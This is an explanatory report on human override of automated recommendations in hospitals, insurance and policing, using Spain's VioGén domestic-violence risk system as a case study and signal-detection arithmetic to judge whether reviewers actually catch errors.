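# Human override of automated recommendations in health care and public safety, and who is accountable for the outcome

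## What an override is and when it exists only on paper

Hospitals, insurers, police forces and child protection agencies use recommendation systems, software that proposes a decision about a person, such as how urgently a patient needs a doctor, whether an insurer should pay for a treatment, or how likely a violent partner is to strike again. The output may be a score, a risk level or a proposed decision. In many of these settings, a member of staff may accept the output or change it, which is called overriding it.

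In a hypothetical emergency department, a nurse sees a triage score beside each new patient's name, from 1 (treat at once) to 5 (can wait). A company built the software and chose the thresholds between scores. The hospital bought the software and wrote a rule that nurses may change any score they think is wrong. The screen has a button for this, but the nurse has not pressed it in a year.

In the story, the company is the designer, the hospital is the operator, the nurse is the reviewer and the patient is the affected person. The patient probably does not know that there was a score. (European lawyers' terms "provider" and "deployer" roughly match designer and operator.) Research on human oversight has mostly concerned the reviewer. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that researchers therefore overlook the affected person's own room to question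 the decision.

Whether the nurse's button protects anyone is impossible to tell from the year of silence alone.

### Override, appeal, audit and shutdown

The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill that U.S. Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced to protect health workers, defines overriding an output as making a decision contrary to it. That definition is usable, but it should also specify that an override concerns one case and comes early enough to change what happens in that case.

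Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two roles for the reviewer, which they call a gate and a switch. At a gate, nothing happens until the reviewer acts, so no patient joins the queue until the nurse confirms the score. At a switch, the software places patients in the queue by itself, and the nurse may move them. A nurse who confirms every score without reading it provides no check, and Baum and Laux argue that an alert, well-prepared person at a switch can give more protection than a perfunctory one at a gate.

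The affected person starts an appeal, normally after the decision. European data protection law includes such a right, which Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* discusses as human review after the fact. *How AI Can Learn From the Law* proposes using human experts only for appeals, so that they spend their time on a limited number of cases. But an appeal can correct only the mistakes that somebody notices and contests, and a patient who waits two hours because of a wrong score has little chance to do either.

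An audit reviews decisions that have already taken effect. It can lead the hospital to retrain staff or the company to change a threshold, but only later patients benefit. As Baum and Laux point out, an audit differs from an override in whether the decisions have taken effect, not in how many hours have passed. A supervisor who checks a day's decisions in one batch before any of them goes out can still override them.

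Switching the system off removes its recommendations for everyone or for a whole class of cases. UC Davis Health in California did this with a chest-worn sensor that tracked vital signs on a bone marrow transplant unit. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the hospital dropped the sensor after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

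*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who corrects one faulty report and also tells colleagues about the pattern, so that a clinical lead can suspend the tool for the conditions it misreads. If the radiologist only corrected the report, they would have to keep correcting the same fault.

### What the reviewer is there to do

Organisations keep a person in the process for several reasons, and seldom record which. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine, including some unrelated to accuracy, such as slowing decisions down or preserving jobs. Four of these matter most for health care and public safety.

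One purpose of an override is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency once ran a system called MIDAS that accused people of benefit fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit found that 93 percent of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent when a human reviewer took part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the reviewers' effect, and 44 percent is still a high error rate. Still, Michigan settled a class action by promising to involve a human in every fraud determination.

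Another reason is to weigh individual circumstances. Crootof, Kaminski and Price imagine software that assumes blood transfusions are available when it estimates the risk of a treatment. That assumption holds for most patients but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows about the refusal can adjust for it.

The other two reasons are to satisfy laws that require human involvement and to have somebody who answers for the result. Unlike the earlier reasons, a reviewer who never looks at the screen can satisfy these two on paper, because the hospital can still show an inspector the override button and name the nurse who was on duty.

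### When an override is only nominal

A nominal override is a right to override that exists in the rules but does little or nothing to stop wrong recommendations from taking effect. The definition deliberately leaves out how often anyone uses the right.

Suppose two hospitals each produce 10,000 triage scores in a year, and someone later establishes which were wrong. To keep the sums simple, assume that changing a wrong score always corrects it and changing a right score always makes it wrong.

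| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores from the software | 20 | 1,000 |
| Scores that nurses changed | 15 | 500 |
| Override rate (share of recommendations changed) | 0.15% | 5% |
| Corrective overrides (the score was wrong) | 15 | 50 |
| Harmful overrides (the score was right) | 0 | 450 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 5 | 1,400 |

Nurses at Hospital A rarely override the software, yet they stop three quarters of its errors. Nurses at Hospital B override it more than thirty times as often. They change one score in twenty and catch one error in twenty, the same share they would catch by choosing patients at random, and they leave more wrong decisions than the software would have made alone. An inspector who looked only at override rates would have wrongly concluded that Hospital B had the better oversight.

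The question about the nurse in the invented case is therefore what would have happened if a score had been wrong. Baum and Laux make the same point about a reviewer who watches closely and changes no output, but would have stopped a defective one. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which a count of button presses cannot show.

### Three explanations of a low override rate

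The software may be right nearly all the time, as at Hospital A. Reviewers then have few occasions to intervene, and managers should leave them alone, because urging them to override more would lead mostly to harmful overrides. But a hospital cannot assume this explanation, because the other two would produce the same record. It needs evidence about errors. One way to get it is to use seeded errors, which are recommendations known to be wrong. A tester places them among real or simulated cases to see whether reviewers catch them.

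Another possibility is that the software makes mistakes the reviewers cannot see. According to Gaube and colleagues, a reviewer can see a mistake only if the relevant information is available and the reviewer notices it and reads it correctly. The triage nurse may not have that information if the screen shows only a "4", without the pulse or blood pressure behind it. Spotting mistakes also depends heavily on what the reviewer knows that the software does not. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that medical models mostly analyse the electronic record, while doctors and nurses also observe how a patient walks and answers questions. A reviewer at an insurer who reads the same file as the software does not have this extra information. The remedies are better information on the screen, more time per case, and training that includes examples of wrong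 recommendations.

Automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants, belongs under this explanation too, although the information may be in plain sight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms that researchers have found in aviation and monitoring tasks. In errors of commission, people act on wrong advice. For example, a nurse starts a large infusion of fluids because a sepsis alert calls for it, although the patient's failing kidneys cannot clear the fluid. In errors of omission, people miss what the system did not flag. The UC Davis sensor measured heart rate, temperature and breathing, but early signs of a bleed in the brain include slurred speech and poor balance, so a nurse who waited for the sensor's alert would have recognised the stroke too late. Errors of omission can be missing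 from the override rate, because when the system raises no alert there may be no recorded recommendation to change.

The remaining explanation is that reviewers see the error but do not feel free to act on it. The sepsis example resembles a real event. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was receiving an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's system flagged sepsis, and the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without adding volume. This is one nurse's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. A newer nurse, or one with no doctor in earshot, might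 have given the fluids. Hart saw the error easily, but a protocol had turned the alert into an order, and objecting to it looked like defiance.

Nobody knows well how common this is. National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in early 2024. Among those whose employers used software to rate how ill patients were, 69 percent said their own assessments did not match the computer's. In workplaces with scores that predict a patient's outcome or complications, 40 percent said they could not change the score to reflect their judgement. The union campaigns against these systems and surveyed its own members, and a mismatch does not show whether the nurse or the computer was right. A nurse who cannot change the score has no override even on paper, which is a more basic problem than fear of a superior.

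Even when clinicians are able to override a recommendation, they can be penalized for doing so in many ways. As drafted, the Right to Override Act forbids retaliation through dismissal, worse shifts, missed promotions, poor performance reviews or the loss of admitting privileges. Throughput targets can also discourage overrides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes among its conditions for oversight that overriding must not harm a person's career under a throughput metric, so a nurse who stops to question a score should not suffer for seeing fewer patients. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) holds that reviewers need motivation as well as understanding and control. A nurse in Hart's position needs explicit authority, protection from reprisal and a workload that leaves room for disagreement; more training would not help. Legislators do not always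 provide these along with the right to override. Azra Bihorac recounts in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that in September 2026 California's governor signed a bill that keeps professional judgement with the clinician and vetoed another that dealt with protection for clinicians who override.

More than one of these explanations can apply on the same ward. The software may be accurate for most patients but not for a few. Night staff may be unable to spot the bad scores, while day staff may spot them but have stopped challenging them.

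### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Suppose one of the scores was wrong, the nurse let it stand, and a patient with internal bleeding died in the waiting room. People will ask who was responsible, and they may mean different things by the question.

The standard account of accountability comes from the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, who treats it as a relation between an actor and a forum in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, ranging from a fine or disciplinary measure to damaging publicity. If any of these elements is missing, there is no accountability in this sense. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates this meaning from the looser use of the word as praise for an organisation that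 behaves well.

Under Bovens's definition, a hospital that logs every override and publishes the totals is transparent but not necessarily accountable, because no particular forum has to examine the log or question anybody about it. Applying the definition also means identifying who answers to whom. The nurse may have to answer to a superior and a professional board, and the hospital to an inspector and a court. The company that set the thresholds may answer only to its customer, the hospital, in which case the patient's family has no forum in which to question the company.

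Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and it depends on what a person could have known and done. A nurse who had forty patients and a screen that hid the reasons for the score may deserve very little blame. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency" to prevent harm. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly warns about scapegoating, because these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control.

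Liability is a legal duty to compensate or be penalised for harm. It can fall on a hospital even when no individual there is to blame, and legislators can change who bears it. Analysts for the California Assembly described a bill under which the developer or user of a medical AI tool could not escape liability by arguing that a health worker's failure to override was the real cause of the harm. Such a rule would change who pays, but it would not settle whether the worker was to blame or whether anyone had to explain the decision to the family.

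It is hard to work out who contributed what in any large organisation, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. He describes several ways for a forum to deal with it: it can hold the organisation to account as a single body, hold whoever is at the top to account, or judge each individual by that person's actual contribution. He thinks the last is the fairest basis for sanctions, and medical disciplinary tribunals already work that way. A nominal override makes their work harder because the nurse's name is on every decision, whether or not the nurse had any real part in it.

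## Setting out what the reviewer may change: Spain's VioGén system

The nurse in the invented hospital knows that nurses may change any score they think is wrong. The nurse does not know whether a doctor has to agree, whether a bad feeling about a patient is reason enough, or which score applies while people argue about it. An operator should settle these points in writing first, because nobody can test whether an override works until its content is clear. Seven questions cover most of it:

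1. Who may override?
2. In which direction may they change the recommendation?
3. On what grounds?
4. Within what time?
5. With what paperwork?
6. With whose approval?
7. What happens automatically if nobody acts?

The answers depend on one another. A nurse who needs a consultant's approval within ten minutes cannot override the recommendation on a night when the consultant is in surgery, however broad the permitted grounds are.

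Police in most of Spain work under detailed written rules on these points. They use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. The Interior Ministry launched it in 2007, and it operates everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own tools. By January 2025 police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments, covering about 831,500 women. The ministry is the designer, the police forces are the operators, and the officer who handles the complaint is the reviewer. The affected people are the woman, her children and the man she accuses.

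### From the interview to the protection measures

The current rules come from the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), a protocol that took effect on 30 June 2025. The officers who take the complaint and begin the investigation fill in a risk form, which the woman must never fill in herself. Officers should check her account against other sources, such as witnesses, relatives, documents and the man himself, and they must complete a first assessment before she leaves the station. They may redo the form until they send the file to the court, which they must do within 72 hours. Only the last version goes into the file.

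The officer marks each indicator on the form as present, absent or unknown. The 2019 version had 35 indicators, according to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms. They covered matters such as weapons, jealousy, escalating threats and whether the woman had told the man she wanted to leave. In the versions Eticas describes, the software added up the answers, giving some more weight than others, and placed the total in a band. The ministry has kept the weights secret, but the 2025 protocol specifies that the software uses no machine learning and that the cut-off points do not change as it runs.

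The system now has four risk bands: low, medium, high and extreme. Until 2025 it had a fifth, lowest band, which officials called "not appreciated" and English-language accounts usually translate as "negligible". The ministry abolished it, partly because the name was hard to reconcile with the serious attacks that some women in that band later suffered.

Each risk level brings measures that the police must apply at once. A woman at low risk gets 24-hour telephone numbers, safety advice, referrals to support services, and follow-up contact by phone or in person. At medium risk, police also make occasional random checks at her home, her workplace and her children's schools. At high risk, they frequently watch the man's movements and ask prosecutors to have him tracked electronically. At extreme risk, officers give the woman constant in-person protection until the man is no longer an imminent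 threat. The step from low to medium probably matters most, because police surveillance starts there and most women are below it. According to Eticas, 87 percent of active cases in 2021 were in the two lowest bands then in use.

Officers later reassess the risk with a second form. For women at medium risk or above, the first reassessment comes within 15 days. After that, officers reassess at least every 72 hours at extreme risk, every seven days at high risk and every 30 days at medium risk. At low risk, they reassess at least every 60 days if a court has imposed measures on the man and every 90 days if it has not.

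### The seven answers for VioGén

| Question | Protocol in force since 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Who may override? | The police officers who carry out the assessment |
| In which direction? | Upward only |
| On what grounds? | Signs that the form's indicators do not reflect, if officers think a higher level would protect the woman better. At reassessments, officers also weigh information from other institutions |
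| Within what time? | At the end of each completed assessment, once the automatic level is visible |
| With what paperwork? | The override clauses require no written reason |
| With whose approval? | The override clauses name no approver |
| What if nobody acts? | The automatic level stands, with its mandatory measures, until the next assessment |

The protocol overstates the officer's authority when it describes the officer as making the final decision on the risk level, whether or not the officer agrees with the system. An officer who thinks a level is too high cannot lower it.

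The restriction makes sense because an officer who wrongly lowers a level may leave a woman without protection she needs, while one who wrongly raises it only makes the police spend time on somebody who was safer than they thought. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), a report by a team from two universities in Valencia, adds that protecting the woman barely restricts the rights of the man she accuses, so the police can tolerate many false alarms. The team would take a different view if judges automatically relied on the level to impose restrictions on him.

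False alarms also take up police staff, though. A police commander in Seville told the New York Times, in an investigation that The Star reprinted in August 2024, that about 20 new cases arrive every day and that protecting every victim would be impossible. Under the 2025 protocol, an officer who cannot provide the measures that a level requires must notify whoever controls the staff and record the problem. Officers can raise a level without permission, but their superiors then have to find the staff. This may well discourage some officers from raising levels, and an operator who copies the rule should watch for this.

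Resources also influenced the bands themselves. Eticas reports that when the designers set the cut-off points for an earlier version, one of their criteria was that the number of women in each band should be proportionate to the resources available for protection. The cut-offs are fixed in advance and the software does not count the officers on duty, so Eticas goes too far when it concludes that the system gives only as many extreme ratings as resources allow. Still, the criterion means that some women are in a lower band partly because resources for protection are limited, and an officer can correct this only one case at a time.

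Officers may raise the risk level because of signs that the indicators do not reflect. Read strictly, this rule does not let them raise it because they think the form gives too little weight to something it asks about. In 2021 a man in northern Spain killed his former girlfriend, Eva Jaular, and their 11-month-old daughter, after VioGén had rated Jaular's risk as low. Six weeks earlier he had stuck a knife into the sofa cushion beside her and remarked on how well it went in. Suppose an officer today has ticked the boxes for threats and weapons in a similar case and still finds the resulting level absurdly low. A sensible officer would treat the manner of the threat as a sign the form had missed and raise the level, but a cautious one might not feel entitled to. An operator can avoid this problem by explicitly allowing overrides when the reviewer thinks the system has misjudged the importance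 of a known fact.

Officers may add observations to an assessment, and the software may prompt them to, but the override clauses do not oblige them to explain anything. Leaving out the written reason makes an override quick. If only reviewers who rejected a recommendation had to give reasons, accepting it with a click would be the easier choice. But without reasons, the ministry cannot easily learn which dangers the form keeps missing. The same protocol is stricter elsewhere. For example, officers who stop following a case because they cannot find the woman must record the specific cause and everything they did to locate her.

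The answer to the last question matters most for women in the lowest band, low risk. If the officer does nothing, a woman keeps that rating and may not be reassessed for up to three months. Under the general rules, the police may also close a case only at this level, and only if no court measures are in force, they have contacted the woman and reassessed her risk, and they see no conditions that could lead to another attack.

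### The officer's answers to the form

The override is the visible way in which an officer can influence the level. A less visible way is to fill in the form.

The ministry's guidance tells officers to let the woman talk freely instead of reading her a list of questions, and then to mark the indicators based on her account. Two police officers and the head of a forensic unit in Valencia told Martínez Garay's team that nearly every indicator requires judgement, however carefully the guidance defines it, and that an officer's prejudices inevitably affect that judgement. For example, one indicator concerns forced sex. If a woman gives in without protest and the man makes no threat, but her earlier refusals led to screaming and insults and she gives in for that reason, some officers would mark the sex as forced and others would not. Officers would also differ on whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated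 or how serious an assault was.

The boxes an officer can tick also depend on what the woman says and how thoroughly the officer investigates. Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack outside Madrid in January 2022. According to the police report, she was tired and wanted to finish the interview and go home. Her neighbours told the New York Times that the police had not interviewed them, nor had they interviewed staff at her children's school, who had noticed signs of trouble. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. Another woman, Luz, repeatedly received low ratings because she was too afraid and ashamed to give a full account to officers, some of whom she knew personally. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme and she received police protection day and night.

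Officers sometimes influence a case before a form is filled in. One woman told Eticas that police had refused to take her complaint and told her to go back to her own country. She travelled to another city, where officers took the complaint and VioGén rated her risk as high. A count of overrides would not have included the refusal, because VioGén had not yet made a recommendation.

Officers' answers can push the automatic level up or down. An officer who senses danger can mark a doubtful indicator as "present", or redo the form with better information before the file goes to court, while one who thinks a woman is exaggerating can mark the same indicator as absent or unknown. The officer cannot lower the resulting level, but the same officer or a colleague will often fill in the next form, and a few different answers may bring the level down. In all these cases, the record shows that the officer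 accepted the automatic level. This would matter even if few officers did it deliberately, because honest differences of interpretation have the same effect.

An operator that wants to know how much discretion its reviewers have therefore also needs to examine the answers officers enter on the form. It can ask two officers to complete the form separately from the same recorded interview and see how often their answers produce different risk levels. It can also keep earlier drafts of the form, since an officer who changes answers shortly after seeing the risk level may in effect be overriding it.

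### Where the 95 percent figure comes from

Almost every account of VioGén mentions that officers keep the automatic level in about 95 percent of cases. Eticas credits the figure to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also traces it to a study from that year. Ten years later, Spanish officials gave the New York Times the same figure. The article gives neither a sample nor a period, so the officials may have had newer data or may have been repeating the old result. The ministry introduced a substantially new form in 2019, and both the 2014 study and the officials' statement predate the 2025 protocol. The figure is therefore weak evidence about what officers do now.

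Eticas argues that such a high rate makes VioGén an automated system in practice, with "minimal and inconsistent human oversight", and that Spain should hold it to the stricter legal requirements for automated decisions. The ministry says the system supports an evaluation by a trained officer, who also considers other factors.

The 95 percent figure cannot settle this dispute. As with Hospital A in the earlier example, officers may leave most levels alone because most are right. But the 95 percent also includes cases where officers thought the level was too high, since VioGén only lets them raise it, and cases where they changed the outcome through their answers to the form. In 2019 the ministry also added a separate calculation for lethal violence, which can automatically raise a negligible or low rating to medium or high. If that calculation raises ratings that officers used to raise by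 hand, the override rate will fall even though women are no less safe.

Five percent is still a meaningful share. If officers had raised the risk level in 5 percent of the 7.1 million assessments so far, they would have done so about 355,000 times. Some of the women assessed would have received police checks that they would not otherwise have had. Nobody outside the ministry can tell how many needed them.

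The override would be nominal if officers often saw signs of danger that the form did not capture and still left the level unchanged. Hemid's case does not clearly show this. The police seem not to have collected the information that might have led them to raise her level, which is a failure of investigation more than of override. Eticas repeats a more suggestive observation from a 2020 source, that officers relied more on the automatic level when the pandemic increased their workload. Eticas gives no numbers, but if the observation is true, it is more informative than the 95 percent figure, because the software does not become more accurate when officers are busier.

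### Repeat attacks and killings

Later reports of harm give some idea of how much there was for officers to correct. According to ministry figures in the New York Times investigation, about 8 percent of women VioGén had rated at negligible risk later reported further harm, as did 14 percent of those rated at low risk. In early 2024 the system had 92,000 active cases, 83 percent of them rated as facing little risk, so these percentages represent thousands of women.

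An earlier study by the system's designers found a lower figure. According to Martínez Garay's team, the designers followed 407 cases from their first assessment. Within three months, 3 of the 211 women rated at negligible risk (1.4 percent) had reported new violence, compared with 17 of the 196 rated at any higher level (8.7 percent). The study was small and short, and three months may be too early to see most repeat violence. By six months, new reports in the whole group had risen from 20 to 49. Both sets of figures also miss any attack that a woman did not report, and women may be less inclined to go back to the police after being told they face little risk.

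The figures on killings are worse. The New York Times examined judicial reports, published between 2010 and 2022, on 98 women killed by a partner or former partner after a VioGén assessment. VioGén had rated 55 of them, or 56 percent, at negligible or low risk. The ministry objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that in others the killer was a different partner. It would not disclose the ratings of all 247 women killed after an assessment since 2007, which would have allowed a better analysis.

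The ministry's objection has some force, and there is another reason to read the number with care. Roughly 83 percent of cases are in the lowest bands, so if the ratings carried no information, roughly 83 percent of the killed women should have come from those bands. The actual share was 56 percent. The comparison is crude, since the killings span more than a decade and the share of women in each band changed over that time. Still, the ratings seem to separate women at greater and lesser risk to some extent, although more than half of the women killed were among those who received the least protection.

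Martínez Garay's team urges caution in blaming VioGén for failing to predict killings, because they are so rare. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create the system, told AlgorithmWatch that about one in 10,000 women who report violence is later killed. According to the designers' own figures, quoted by Eticas, the calculation for lethal violence flags 84 percent of the cases that end in a killing and correctly leaves 60 percent of the others unflagged. At those rates, if 100,000 women report violence and 10 of them will be killed, the calculation would flag about eight of the ten, along with roughly 40,000 women who would not be killed. No police force can guard 40,000 people to save eight, and an officer who looks at the flagged cases has little to tell the eight apart from the rest. Martínez Garay's team concludes that no risk assessment can reasonably be expected to eliminate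 such killings.

The team is more favourable about VioGén's record on repeat violence in general. The system is good at identifying low risk, in that most women with that rating do not report another attack. It is weaker at identifying high risk, where many predicted attacks never happen, though police protection may have prevented some of them. The ministry credits the system with helping to cut repeat attacks from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent. The team finds the ministry's claims of success consistent with the available data, but warns that it is hard to know what would have happened without the system. It also found signs that women born outside Spain receive less protection, or less effective protection, and asked the ministry to look into this. All these findings rest on data that the team calls scarce and incomplete.

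Eticas reached harsher conclusions from weaker evidence. It interviewed 31 women who had been through the system, found through a network of survivors, and consulted seven lawyers. More than 80 percent of the women described problems with the questionnaire, and 35 percent did not know what rating they had received. In elDiario.es' *Victims denounce failures in VioGén, the algorithm against gender violence* (2022), ministry sources dismissed the audit as lacking academic rigour because it rested on 31 interviews, when the police had carried out more than five million assessments.

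The objection to the small sample is fair for percentages drawn from the interviews, which Eticas itself warned do not generalise. But 31 interviews are enough to show that a problem exists, for example that some women answer the questions while in shock. The objection also does not apply to the 95 percent figure, which Eticas took from elsewhere. And the ministry is poorly placed to make it, because its sources confirmed to elDiario.es that it had refused Eticas access to the data, even though Eticas had offered a free audit of the system.

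A better criticism concerns the audit's statistical part. Eticas studied 126 women who had reported their partner to the police and whom that partner later killed. It counted a case as a failure of detection if the woman had no protection order, and on that basis reported that VioGén systematically gave lower ratings to women without children. But judges issue protection orders, and Eticas did not have the ratings. There were also only 21 women without children in the sample. The finding may be a reason to investigate, but it is not evidence of how the software treats childless women. (Confusingly, the number 55 turns up here too. In the Eticas audit it is the number of killed women who did have a protection order.)

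Judges are supposed to be another check on a wrong rating, but the rating can influence them too. In 2016 a judge refused a restraining order to Stefany González Escarraman, a 26-year-old living near Seville, citing VioGén's finding of negligible risk and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state. When courts or other institutions rely on a rating, an officer's failure to raise it can affect more than police protection.

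### Other ways to divide the decision

British police have used a checklist called DASH for the same kind of case. AlgorithmWatch describes it as essentially a paper list that helps officers form a picture of the situation. Unlike VioGén, DASH does not calculate a risk level, so officers have no automatic result to override. There is no risk that they will defer to a score, but a woman whose officer is inexperienced or does not take her seriously also lacks the protection a score would give her. Providing that protection was one of the reasons for building VioGén. According to Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who advised on its development, investigations previously depended on the individual officer's experience.

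Ambulance dispatch shows why an upward-only rule does not suit every service. Call-takers commonly work through scripted questions, and software turns the answers into a priority. If a dispatch centre lets them change that priority, they have to do so within seconds, without waiting for approval. Each call they raise may also delay an ambulance for another patient. If they could only raise priorities, the top category would slowly fill up until crews could no longer use it to decide whom to reach first. The centre might therefore let call-takers raise a priority on their own and lower one with the agreement of a clinician in the room, and have a supervisor review a sample of both kinds of change the next day.

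In a prison, the power to lower a risk rating matters more than the power to raise it, because a wrong high rating can deprive a prisoner of months or years of freedom. An override that only let staff raise ratings would not correct that error. The Catalan government uses a tool called RisCanvi to estimate several risks that prisoners pose, including violent reoffending, and staff and courts may take its ratings into account when they decide on a prisoner's regime or release. Martínez Garay's team found that RisCanvi, like VioGén, identifies low risk fairly well but produces many false alarms at the high end. The team recommends that a low rating should open the way to a less strict regime, but a high one should not automatically lead to a stricter one. The people who run RisCanvi seem to agree, but the team wants clear guidelines and wants courts to understand the limits of the ratings.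 Prosecutors tend to give great weight to a medium or high rating when a court reviews a prisoner's classification, so caution among prison staff may not be enough to protect a prisoner whose rating is wrong.

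## Measuring whether overrides catch errors

Police in Spain reportedly leave VioGén's risk level unchanged in 95 percent of cases and override it in the other 5 percent. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, cites the 95 percent figure in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as an example of what outside auditors should examine. An auditor has to split the override rate into its parts to find out whether such a low rate is a bad sign.

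### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Three quantities determine the override rate. Let e be the system's error rate, the share of its recommendations that are wrong. Let d be the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer changes, and f the share of right recommendations that the reviewer changes. Then:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

The first term is the corrective overrides and the second is the harmful ones. As in the earlier hospital example, we assume that changing a wrong recommendation always corrects it.

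In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the software gets 100 wrong, so e is 10 percent. Two reviewers each go through every case and override the software 50 times.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 100 | 30 | 5 |
| Right recommendations spoiled, out of 900 | 20 | 45 |
| d | 30% | 5% |
| f | 2.2% | 5% |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions left | 90 | 140 |

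The software alone would have left 100 wrong decisions. Reviewer A reduces that to 90 and Reviewer B raises it to 140, so the operator would do better with no reviewer than with B. Their override rates are identical. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises advice from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the automated recommendation. This advice would not distinguish A from B either, because they apply the recommendation equally often.

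If both kinds of mistake do the same harm, review helps only when more than half of the overrides are corrective. The share of corrective overrides is 60 percent for A and 10 percent for B.

The result also depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose the designer improves it so that only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, while A still catches 30 percent of errors and wrongly overrides 2.2 percent of correct recommendations. A would then catch 6 errors but introduce about 22, leaving 36 wrong decisions instead of the 20 from the software alone. With these values of d and f, A reduces errors only if the software is wrong more than about 7 percent of the time. A real reviewer might become more cautious about overriding as the software improved, but an operator shouldn't count on that and should measure again after every major update.

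### Sensitivity and threshold

Reviewers can miss errors because they cannot tell wrong recommendations from right ones, or because they can tell but want to be very sure before they act. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on tasks like spotting aircraft on radar, distinguishes these two causes. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring AI systems in these terms, with the reviewer gathering cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify stepping in.

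Imagine that every case leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer overrides when suspicion passes a certain level, the threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong recommendations and the average for right ones, in standard deviations. Its usual symbol is d′, pronounced "d prime" (it is a different quantity from the d in the formula above), and the calculation is:

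d′ = z(d) − z(f)

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For Reviewer A, z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.022) is −2.01, so d′ is about 1.5. For Reviewer B, both values are −1.64, so d′ is 0, meaning B is as likely to suspect a correct recommendation as a wrong one.

Managers who worry about a low override rate often want reviewers to override more, which means lowering the threshold for an override. If A lowered the threshold enough to catch 50 errors instead of 30, A would also override about 62 correct recommendations. That would leave about 112 wrong decisions, more than the software would make alone.

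The lower threshold could still be the right choice. Suppose that in all 100 errors the software told a seriously ill patient to wait, and that each such mistake does three units of harm, while seeing a healthier patient too early does one. The software alone then does 300 units of harm. With Reviewer A, the total is 230 at the present threshold and 212 at the lower one. The best threshold therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and the operator should decide that openly instead of leaving each nurse to guess.

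No threshold would rescue Reviewer B. If B overrode 200 cases instead of 50, B would catch 20 errors and spoil 180 right recommendations.

These calculations assume that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, and a single pair of values for d and f is not enough to test that assumption. The results are most useful for comparing reviewers who work under the same conditions.

A reviewer like B can also have a very high override rate. Prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and unusual doses, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. Many of those dismissals are sensible, since a warning may be correct in general but irrelevant to the patient. Suppose 900 of 1,000 alerts are pointless and 100 matter. A careful doctor dismisses 870 of the pointless alerts and 10 of the important ones, an override rate of 88 percent. A colleague who closes 95 percent of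 alerts without reading them dismisses 855 pointless ones and 95 important ones. The colleague's override rate is only seven points higher, but the colleague's d and f are both 95 percent, so d′ is 0.

People who supervise AI agents, software that carries out tasks in many steps, tend to approve recommendations rather than dismiss them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must keep approving an agent's next step stop paying close attention to what they approve. They click "approve" for the same reason tired doctors click "dismiss", because that button lets them get on with their work. Inattention can therefore produce an override rate close to 100 percent or close to zero, depending on the screen's design.

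### Seeded errors

An operator can read the override rate from its logs, but it has to estimate d and f. The most direct way to estimate d is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

The EDPS recommends a version of this called Threat Image Projection, which comes from security screening. The software inserts realistic but fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. The EDPS values it mainly for keeping people alert, but it also produces a running estimate of the catch rate. *Human review*, part of the audit guidance from the ICO, the British regulator, similarly suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information.

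A test made up only of wrong recommendations would give full marks to somebody who changed everything, so the tester also needs recommendations known to be right. Alternatively, if an audit has produced a decent estimate of the software's error rate, the operator can work out f by rearranging the formula:

f = (override rate − e × d) ÷ (1 − e)

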